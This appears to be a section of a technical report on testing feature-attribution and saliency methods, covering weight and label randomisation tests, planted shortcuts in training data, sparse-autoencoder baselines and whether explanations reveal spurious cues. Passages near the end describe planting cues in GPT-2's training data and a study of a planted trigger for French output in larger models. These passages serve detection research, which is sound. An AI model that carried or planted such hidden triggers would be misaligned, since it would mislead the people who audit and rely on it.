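The label test compares maps from two networks with the same architecture, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, so on new images it does no better than guessing. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses gave the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

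Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity between maps. Two are rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with their signs and one with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in each region. Pairs of maps made of Gaussian noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four, which gives a baseline for unrelated maps.

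Three of the tested methods have not yet appeared in this report. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each rectified linear unit (ReLU) on the backward pass. GradCAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies the outputs of these two methods.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. In the weight test, the maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomised. For one X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a trained network and from one with completely random weights.

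For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, and a toy example shows the effect. An image has six pixels, two black (0) and four white (1). For two linear models with different weights, gradient times input could give (0, 0, 2, 2, −2, −2) and (0, 0, 2, −2, 2, −2). The signed correlation between these is 0, but their absolute values are identical, so a map of absolute values would show the same four white pixels for both models.

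### Why the maps look like edges

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The two looked very similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants.

They traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

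$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 otherwise. In a uniform region the neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens even if the filter is random.

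A classifier may well rely on edges, so a map full of them could be right. But nobody can tell by looking whether the map shows what the classifier uses or just the edges in the photograph, and a viewer who expects the bird's outline to matter will readily accept the map in both cases.

### What follows from a pass or a fail

If a method gives the same map whatever the network's weights are, the map contains no information about what the network learned. But a map that changes with the weights may still describe both the original and the randomised network incorrectly.

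A method can pass both tests with near-perfect scores and still explain nothing. For example, it could add up all the weights, use the total to seed a random number generator, and return the resulting noise as its map. The map would be the same every time for the same network, but randomising any layer would produce an unrelated one.

Gupta and Arora (2019) present a less extreme case in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They compute gradient times input for every label, not just the predicted one. A pixel keeps a positive score only if no other label gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other pixels become blank.

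On VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, these maps turned almost blank when any layer was random, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. In the label test, the outline of a handwritten 3 disappeared. Gupta and Arora explain that with random gradients, every label is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score for a pixel. With 1,000 labels, the predicted one has the highest or lowest score for only about two pixels in 1,000, and the rest go blank. The rule would have this effect even if it kept the wrong pixels on a trained network.

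Whether the maps are right depends on the question. Suppose one pixel contributes 5 to the score for "cat" and 6 to the score for "dog", and a second pixel contributes 4 and −3, so "cat" wins by 9 to 3. The rule blanks the first pixel, although it supplied more than half of the winning score. The map is therefore wrong about where the 9 came from, but it is a reasonable account of why the network chose "cat" over "dog", because without the first pixel the lead would grow from 6 to 7. The randomisation tests can't distinguish between these questions. The evidence that the maps are sensible on trained networks is that they look about as good as the ordinary ones.

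### The verdict depends on the task

A method can also fail the test when its maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may therefore respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. Correct maps of the two networks would then look alike. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since many of its photographs show one centred object.

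They therefore built tasks on which trained and random networks should differ. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some images contained a rectangle or circle as well as a digit, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the added shape. For a third, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. On the tasks with two objects, it also highlighted the object that determined the label.

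A single task on which the maps differ is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, though Yona and Greenfeld show example images without reporting similarity scores. Even if the bone-age map happens to be correct, a doctor still learns nothing from it about the trained network, because an untrained network would have produced the same map.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass once the task is suitable.

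### What survives when the top layers are random

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly in the weight test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, however, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that these two methods identified regions that mattered more to the network than those identified by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. They measured this by blurring each method's highest-scoring regions in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring is a form of ablation, so the usual doubts about altered images apply, as they acknowledge. Still, they found two reasons to doubt that the weight test ranks methods correctly.

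The similarity measure rewards noise. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which brings the factor close to zero, the best possible result in this test. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they do well partly for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

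Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layers above them can either, and a correct map gives the lake a score of zero before and after randomisation. Strong activations persist too. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

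Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, add to this. In ResNet-34, a network built around them, randomising one late layer left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with their original values. The relevance propagation map also barely changed, as a faithful map should when the output barely changes, but the randomisation test would have given a noisier method a better score.

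Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights. They would use the test only to check whether an explanation changes at all when the weights are randomised, not to rank the methods whose explanations do change.

### Repairs

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two changes to the randomisation test. The first reduces noise by averaging the maps from 50 slightly disturbed copies of each image before the comparison. With this change, gradient methods lost some of their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

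The other change drops the comparison of two maps. It measures the complexity of each map and reports the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map of the random network, and $p_b$ the share of pixels whose scores fall in bin $b$ of a histogram. If the original scores fill four bins in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy $\xi$ is 0.94. If randomising the network spreads the scores evenly over the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is 0.47. Noise seeded by the weights has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it would get about zero instead of the top score.

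This measure uses a histogram, which does not record where the scores are, so a map with every high score moved to a different pixel would also get zero. The measure also assumes that a correct explanation of a random network is more complex than one of a trained network, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and a random one. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients, and no method ranked best in every setting. In some settings, GradCAM and two others ranked below random attribution, though by small margins. The researchers also scored the tests from 0 to 1 by checking whether results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Over 16 settings, the original test averaged 0.61, the version with averaged maps 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65, a modest gain. The explanations from all ten methods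 changed to some extent when the model did, so all ten passed the yes-or-no form of the test.

### Object detectors

An object detector has to place a box around each object as well as label it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) explained both outputs for three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. They judged the saliency maps from randomised detectors by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture had changed and whether the map still resembled an edge detector's output. The maximum score was 7, counting points for these criteria and for passing at all.

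The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with the older SSD. With Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5, but guided backpropagation scored 1 because randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in its maps.

These results rest on 15 detections and subjective scores. Guided backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on this detector. This explains guided backpropagation's score of 7, which is not evidence of how it behaves on other networks.

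### Random baselines for language models

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation inside a language model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept the model uses. Attribution to these features is informative only if the features reflect something the model learned. A common check is an automatic interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes the feature, and then a model predicts from that description where else the feature is active.

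In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of the weight test to this score. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the models' initial weights, from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens. In a further control, they replaced the token vectors in a trained model with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared.

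For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. The noise control result suggests that random models score well because their layers still pass on which token is present. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on one particular word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, but features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Trained models therefore contain something that random ones lack, and the interpretability score mostly fails to detect it.

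Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had fixed random directions for its features, another had fixed random rules for when a feature responds, and a third could adjust its directions but had to keep them close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the reported interpretability scores were 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In the same order, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing a fact without disturbing others.

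The comparison is less damaging than it appears from these numbers. In editing, only the third version kept up with the trained autoencoders, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in new, learned directions. Autoencoders with fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 in editing. They matched trained ones at detecting concepts (both scored 0.70 in one setting), probably because some features in a dictionary of 73,728 will correlate with almost any concept.

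Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

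The models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The overlap that Heap and colleagues saw grew with model size, so there is little reason to assume that it disappears in larger models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places such results in a wider pattern. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. In a similar demonstration on 300 film-review sentences, parts of a BERT model with entirely random weights correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations beat chance. The correlations would probably not survive correction for the number of comparisons. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because random layers preserve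 information about which words are present.

### Running the test today

The tester should randomise the whole network, or work upwards from the input, so that no learned features remain below the randomised layers. The tester should then confirm that the outputs have changed, because an explanation need not change if the outputs don't. Signed scores should keep their signs. Binder and colleagues recommend scaling each map by its root mean square, since a single extreme pixel can distort a scale based on the minimum and maximum. The software library Quantus includes both of Hedström and colleagues' repairs.

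Two further runs help to catch noise. The first repeats the method on the unchanged network, because LIME and sampled Shapley values vary from run to run and the tester needs to know by how much. The second applies the method after changing the weights by too little to affect any prediction. The map should hardly change, because the function is practically the same, whereas a method that returns noise would produce a completely new map.

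For a finding that comes with a score, such as the accuracy of a description, one random network is too few. With $B$ random networks, of which $b$ score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, $p$ is 2/21, or 0.095. The language model doesn't need to be retrained, but an autoencoder has to be trained afresh for each random copy. *The Dead Salmons* also lists milder baselines, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained version of the model. The baseline should fit the claim. For example, a test of whether a result goes beyond the meanings of single words should keep the trained token vectors in the random copy.

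| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes** | Pass: the method responds to the weights, rightly or wrongly | Fail: the explanation is no evidence of what this network learned |
| **Output hardly changes** | The explanation may be unstable or noisy | Expected, so the tester should randomise more of the network |

If a method fails, repeating the test on images with two objects can show whether the method ignores the weights or the first task was unsuitable. The tester still has to check whether the explanation is correct when a method passes, for instance by planting a feature that the network must use.

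## Planting a feature in the training data

Some film reviews state a rating, such as "3 out of 10", and a classifier trained on them can learn to rely on the rating and largely ignore the rest of the text. To test whether attribution methods reveal this, Bastings and colleagues planted similar cues in the training data. They use the term "shortcut" for a rule that a model learns from its training data and that would fail if the data changed slightly.

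### The shortcut protocol

Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut, and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
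3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Verify that the first model relies on the shortcut.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens of the synthetic test texts by their importance to the first model.
6. Score the rankings by precision@k, where k is the number of planted tokens, and by depth.

The planted tokens, such as #0 and #1, occur nowhere in the original data, so no real text contradicts the rule. There were three types of shortcut:

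- With a single token, #1 makes any text positive and #0 makes any text negative. "A dull #1 film" counts as positive.
- With a token in context, #0 and #1 have this effect only if the text also contains a third special token, "contoken". "A dull #1 film" stays negative, but "A dull #1 film with a contoken plot" is positive.
- With an ordered pair, the label depends on which token comes first. "A #0 dull #1 film" is negative and "A #1 dull #0 film" is positive. Either token alone means nothing.

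For the two-token types, the researchers also inserted lone special tokens into part of the original data without changing the labels. A model that reacted to a lone token would therefore make mistakes in training.

They used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), full reviews (IMDB, about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained two models on each dataset: BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time.

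### What the two checks establish

The models trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the synthetic test texts correctly. The models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. This shows that the other words in a text didn't predict its label, so a model had to use the planted tokens to do better than chance. The models trained on mixed data could also still classify unmodified texts, on which accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

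The checks don't show how a model uses the tokens, because every synthetic test text contains the whole pair. A model that ignored "contoken" and used only #0 or #1 would still score 100%, as would one that used only the first token of an ordered pair. Such rules would cause errors on the training texts that contain lone tokens, so the models probably learned more than that, but neither check measures it. Adding a lone #1 to negative reviews would test directly whether the model still classifies them as negative. This uncertainty doesn't arise in networks whose weights are set by hand.

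If a model used only one token of a pair, a correct attribution would get a precision@2 of about 0.5. Gradient norms scored almost exactly that on the LSTM's two-token tasks. On the toxic comments, reliance on one token does not explain the low score. LIME, which scores tokens by removing them, reached 0.96 on the token-in-context version of that task, so both tokens must have affected the output. On the long film reviews, no method scored above 0.73 for the same type of shortcut, so the model may have used only one token there.

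Even in a model that has learned the rule perfectly, the two tokens may not matter equally. Suppose the model outputs 1 for a positive review, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a neutral one. Adding #1 and "contoken" to a neutral review raises the output to 1. Deleting either token returns it to 0, so the two are equally important when measured by deletion. But replacing #1 with #0 changes the output from 1 to −1, twice the change from deleting "contoken". Precision@2 requires only that both tokens outrank every other word, not that they score equally.

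That weaker requirement can also be too strict, because some synthetic reviews already have the sentiment that the shortcut dictates. If a glowing review also contains a positive pair, deleting one planted token may change nothing, and crediting the word "superb" is not clearly a mistake. Bastings and colleagues repeated their tests on texts where the shortcut reversed the original label and got very similar results, so this overlap probably did not affect their conclusions much.

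### Results for two 2022 classifiers

The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets. All values come from a single training run per model. Both models are tiny by current standards, with 109 million parameters for BERT and about 5 million for the LSTM.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
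| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

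The best method for one model was among the worst for the other. The L2 norm of the gradient found the planted tokens almost every time in BERT, but only about half of them on six of the nine LSTM tasks. Gradient times input found every planted token in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

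Success on the easy task also didn't carry over to harder ones. The precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 on single tokens to 0.35 on the token-in-context task with long reviews. Its average depth there was 212, compared with 161 for a random ordering, so it often ranked one of the two tokens lower than chance would. Precision can also make a method look worse than it is. The L2 norm's lowest precision on the LSTM was 0.37, for single tokens in toxic comments, but its average depth there was 2, so the planted token was usually near the top.

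### How much the settings matter

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how the user reduces each token's vector to one number. On BERT, one choice gives near-perfect results and the other gives scores of about 0.4. For example, if two tokens have gradients (5, −4, −1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), their L2 norms are 6.5 and 0.37, so the first token ranks far ahead. Their averages are 0 and 0.2, which reverses the order because the first token's positive and negative entries cancel. An earlier study that used averages ranked single planted tokens first only 12–13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues blame the averaging for this poor result.

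Integrated gradients depends heavily on its baseline. For single tokens in long reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.59 with a zero baseline, 0.99 with BERT's mask token and 0.28 with its padding token. Precision also depends on whether the user explains the model's raw score or the probability computed from it. With the mask baseline, precision on single tokens in toxic comments was about 0.7 for the raw score and less than 0.3 for the probability. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

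LIME's precision depends on how many altered copies of the text it uses. On the same toxic comments, increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 raised precision from 0.67 to 0.98, and increasing it to 3,000 added little. Precision also depended on what replaced a removed word. On the token-in-context task with short sentences, it was 0.88 with BERT's "unknown word" token and 0.62 with its mask token. BERT's fine-tuning had included the "unknown word" token but not the mask token, which fits the view that ablation is fair only when the model's training included similar alterations.

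A bad score may therefore reflect one configuration more than the method itself. A good score can be misleading too. If a researcher tries nine versions of LIME and reports the best one, they have used the planted answer to choose it, and a user with a real model has no such answer.

### Making the cue indispensable

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their photographs on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the two animals apart. The network assigned 97% of backgrounds without animals to the matching class. They concluded that it had learned the background, and used a mask covering the whole background as the correct explanation.

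In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute this. They found that a network trained on the same images does well on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. Either cue is enough, as in the OR example, so a map that highlights the dog isn't necessarily wrong. Removing the dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background, which still shows that a dog was there.

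The scores also depend on which mask is used as the correct explanation. Against a mask of the whole background, 13 of 15 methods had a structural similarity between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two were below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues also used a second mask, which weights the background by the method's own map of that background without an animal. Against this mask, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and one rose from 0.075 to 0.98. A high score against the second mask mostly shows that a method's map of the background is similar with and without an animal, which could also be true of an incorrect method.

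Zhou and colleagues make their cue indispensable by weakening everything else. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, no two-class model can expect an accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ the labels are coin flips, and only the cue predicts them. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is less than one in $10^{40}$, so a network that reaches this accuracy must be using the cue. The second check in the shortcut protocol gives a similar guarantee, but only for the synthetic texts.

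A network can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the network can soundly classify an image as negative because it has no watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to any region where a cue could have appeared.

They applied this to pairs of easily confused bird species, with five cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. In these 70, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with 40% for an evenly spread map. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Making a cue fainter didn't consistently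 change the scores, except that SHAP did worse on fainter watermarks, even though people are most likely to need help with faint cues.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the rest of the image deserves some credit. Take $r = 0.8$ and a perfect classifier. The cue alone gives an accuracy of 1, the rest of the image alone at most 0.8, and no information 0.5. If the rest reaches 0.8, the cue's Shapley value is

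$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.35$$

out of a total gain of 0.5, or 70% of the credit. This is the minimum, since a less informative remainder would leave more for the cue. Even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, followed the expected decline with rising $r$ only for watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer got more than 97% of the labels right, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, while making up 7.9% of the words. This may be because an LSTM, like a transformer, mixes information between positions, but the attention weights still don't help a reader identify the words the model used.

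They also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. On the same task, most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. The researchers then made only the articles in one half of each review informative and set those in the other half at random. The models still selected almost only articles, but some of these came from the uninformative half. The models' design guarantees that the classifier receives only the selected words, but not that every selected word affects the classification.

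Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen attribution method before using it to interpret a real model. To do this, researchers train a similar model that must use a known cue and check that the method finds the cue.

### Comparing importance between models

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduce BAM, a benchmark that tests whether a method gives a cue more credit in one case than in another, without specifying how much credit the cue deserves. They pasted 10 kinds of object into 10 kinds of scene, with every combination equally common, to make 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On images without the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the second's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore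 give an object, such as a dog, more credit in the first network than in the second.

BAM has three measures. The first is the difference between the object region's scores in the two networks. The second uses only the scene network and counts how often the object gets a lower score than the scenery it covers, which happens about half the time for random regions. For the third, the researchers adjust the pixels of a pasted dog until it hardly affects a network's output, and count how often the region's score changes by less than 10%.

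GradCAM did well on all three measures. Plain gradients gave few false positives on the second and third, but showed little contrast between the networks on the first. The first measure is needed because a map of zeros would never highlight the wrong object. On the third measure, most of the other methods gave the functionless dog a much higher score in over 80% of images. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, this is probably because they multiply by the pixel values, which also kept the bird visible in the randomisation tests.

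In a more fine-grained test, Yang and Kim added dogs to the images of only some scene classes. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing them cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, removing them lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network could always rely on the scenery alone. The 19-point drop suggests that this network also used the dogs, but it still recognised most of the forests without them, so the dog may have been unnecessary in any particular image.

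Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails such an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but they accept that passing does not guarantee the method will work on real images.

### Planted cues in decoder language models

BERT reads a whole text at once and, in these tests, outputs only a label. Most current language models are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted cues in film reviews used to train GPT-2, a decoder from 2019. They replaced actors' names so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained the model to answer A for negative or B for positive.

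The cues were much rarer than in the shortcut protocol. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names, GPT-2 correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with their original actors, but only 54% when the "bad" actor replaced them. For negative reviews, substituting the "good" actor cut accuracy from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review whose planted name contradicted its sentiment. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when the names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time.

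By copying activations between versions of a review with different names, the researchers traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers. They built an attribution method on this finding, head-based token attribution, which scores token $i$ as

$$S_i = \sum_{h \in H} a_{h,i}\; D(x_i W_h)$$

Here $H$ is the set of heads that push strongly towards either label, $a_{h,i}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from the last position to token $i$, and $x_i$ is the token's vector as it enters the head's layer. $W_h$ maps $x_i$ to what the head would pass on, and $D$ measures how strongly the result favours one label over the other.

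The test measured how well each method's scores separated the planted name from random names in the same reviews. By AUROC, the new method and LIME did about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold. It also needs only one pass through the model, while LIME used 3,000. Switching off the selected heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, so these heads account for most of that loss.

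The comparison favours the new method because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how this model handles this cue. They also point out that when a model does take the whole sentence into account, it may well gather the result at the final full stop, and the method would then wrongly credit the full stop.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a related problem in larger decoders with a planted trigger for French output. It ranks sparse-autoencoder features by gradient times activation. At layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features were in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts with the trigger. *LLM Forensics* presents this run as a warning, because a late feature can score highly for helping to produce French words even if changing it doesn't control the trigger. A high score may therefore mislead someone who wants to disable the trigger, even when the feature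 does contribute to the output.

### Cues that nobody has named

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which feature to look for. A hospital that receives a finished model does not know whether the model relies on a label in the corner of an X-ray, and wants to find out from the explanations.

Users may not act on an explanation even when it shows the cue. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median answers for the three attribution methods tested were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the attribution maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

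In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then separated known cues from unknown ones. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs with one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network used its cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as defective if it switched more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

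The table shows structural similarities for the tag in the hand X-rays, from which the networks estimated bone age. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
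| Defective and sound networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Defective and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The encouraging scores in the first row are not far above those in the second. The maps also highlight the tag for a network that doesn't use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a defect. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in the first row and the most false alarms. None of the four methods revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

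The last row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The results for guided backpropagation support this conclusion, since its maps from the two networks look much alike. The maps from the other three methods had low similarity, but noisy maps from any two separately trained networks may differ this much. Comparing two sound networks would show how much maps differ because of separate training alone. In any case, the user would have only one network and could not make such a comparison.

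Their study of 200 people tests this more directly. Participants rated models on the same five-point scale, and only half were warned that there might be a misleading cue. Without the warning, the median rating of a defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation: SmoothGrad, a ranking of influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a class. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. With the warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV tests only concepts that the user names, so the user must already suspect a cue to confirm it this way.

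*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a cue, a person still has to notice that evidence and understand what it means.

The person also has to look at the right examples. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that most evaluations show people only inputs that contain the fault, as if someone had already solved the problem of finding them. If a cue occurs in 0.3% of texts, as the actors' names did in GPT-2's training data, a reviewer who reads explanations for 100 random texts has only a 26% chance of seeing it even once:

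$$1 - 0.997^{100} \approx 0.26$$

A 95% chance takes about 1,000 texts, and seeing a highlighted name once is unlikely to be enough to raise suspicion.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) start from the data instead of the explanations. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text. The researchers keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then check whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that contain the pattern but belong to a different class. A language model then edits the pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

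They tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" raises the odds of a contradiction by a factor of 2.86, but that doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model. They confirmed none on film reviews, so the procedure doesn't find a fault in every classifier.

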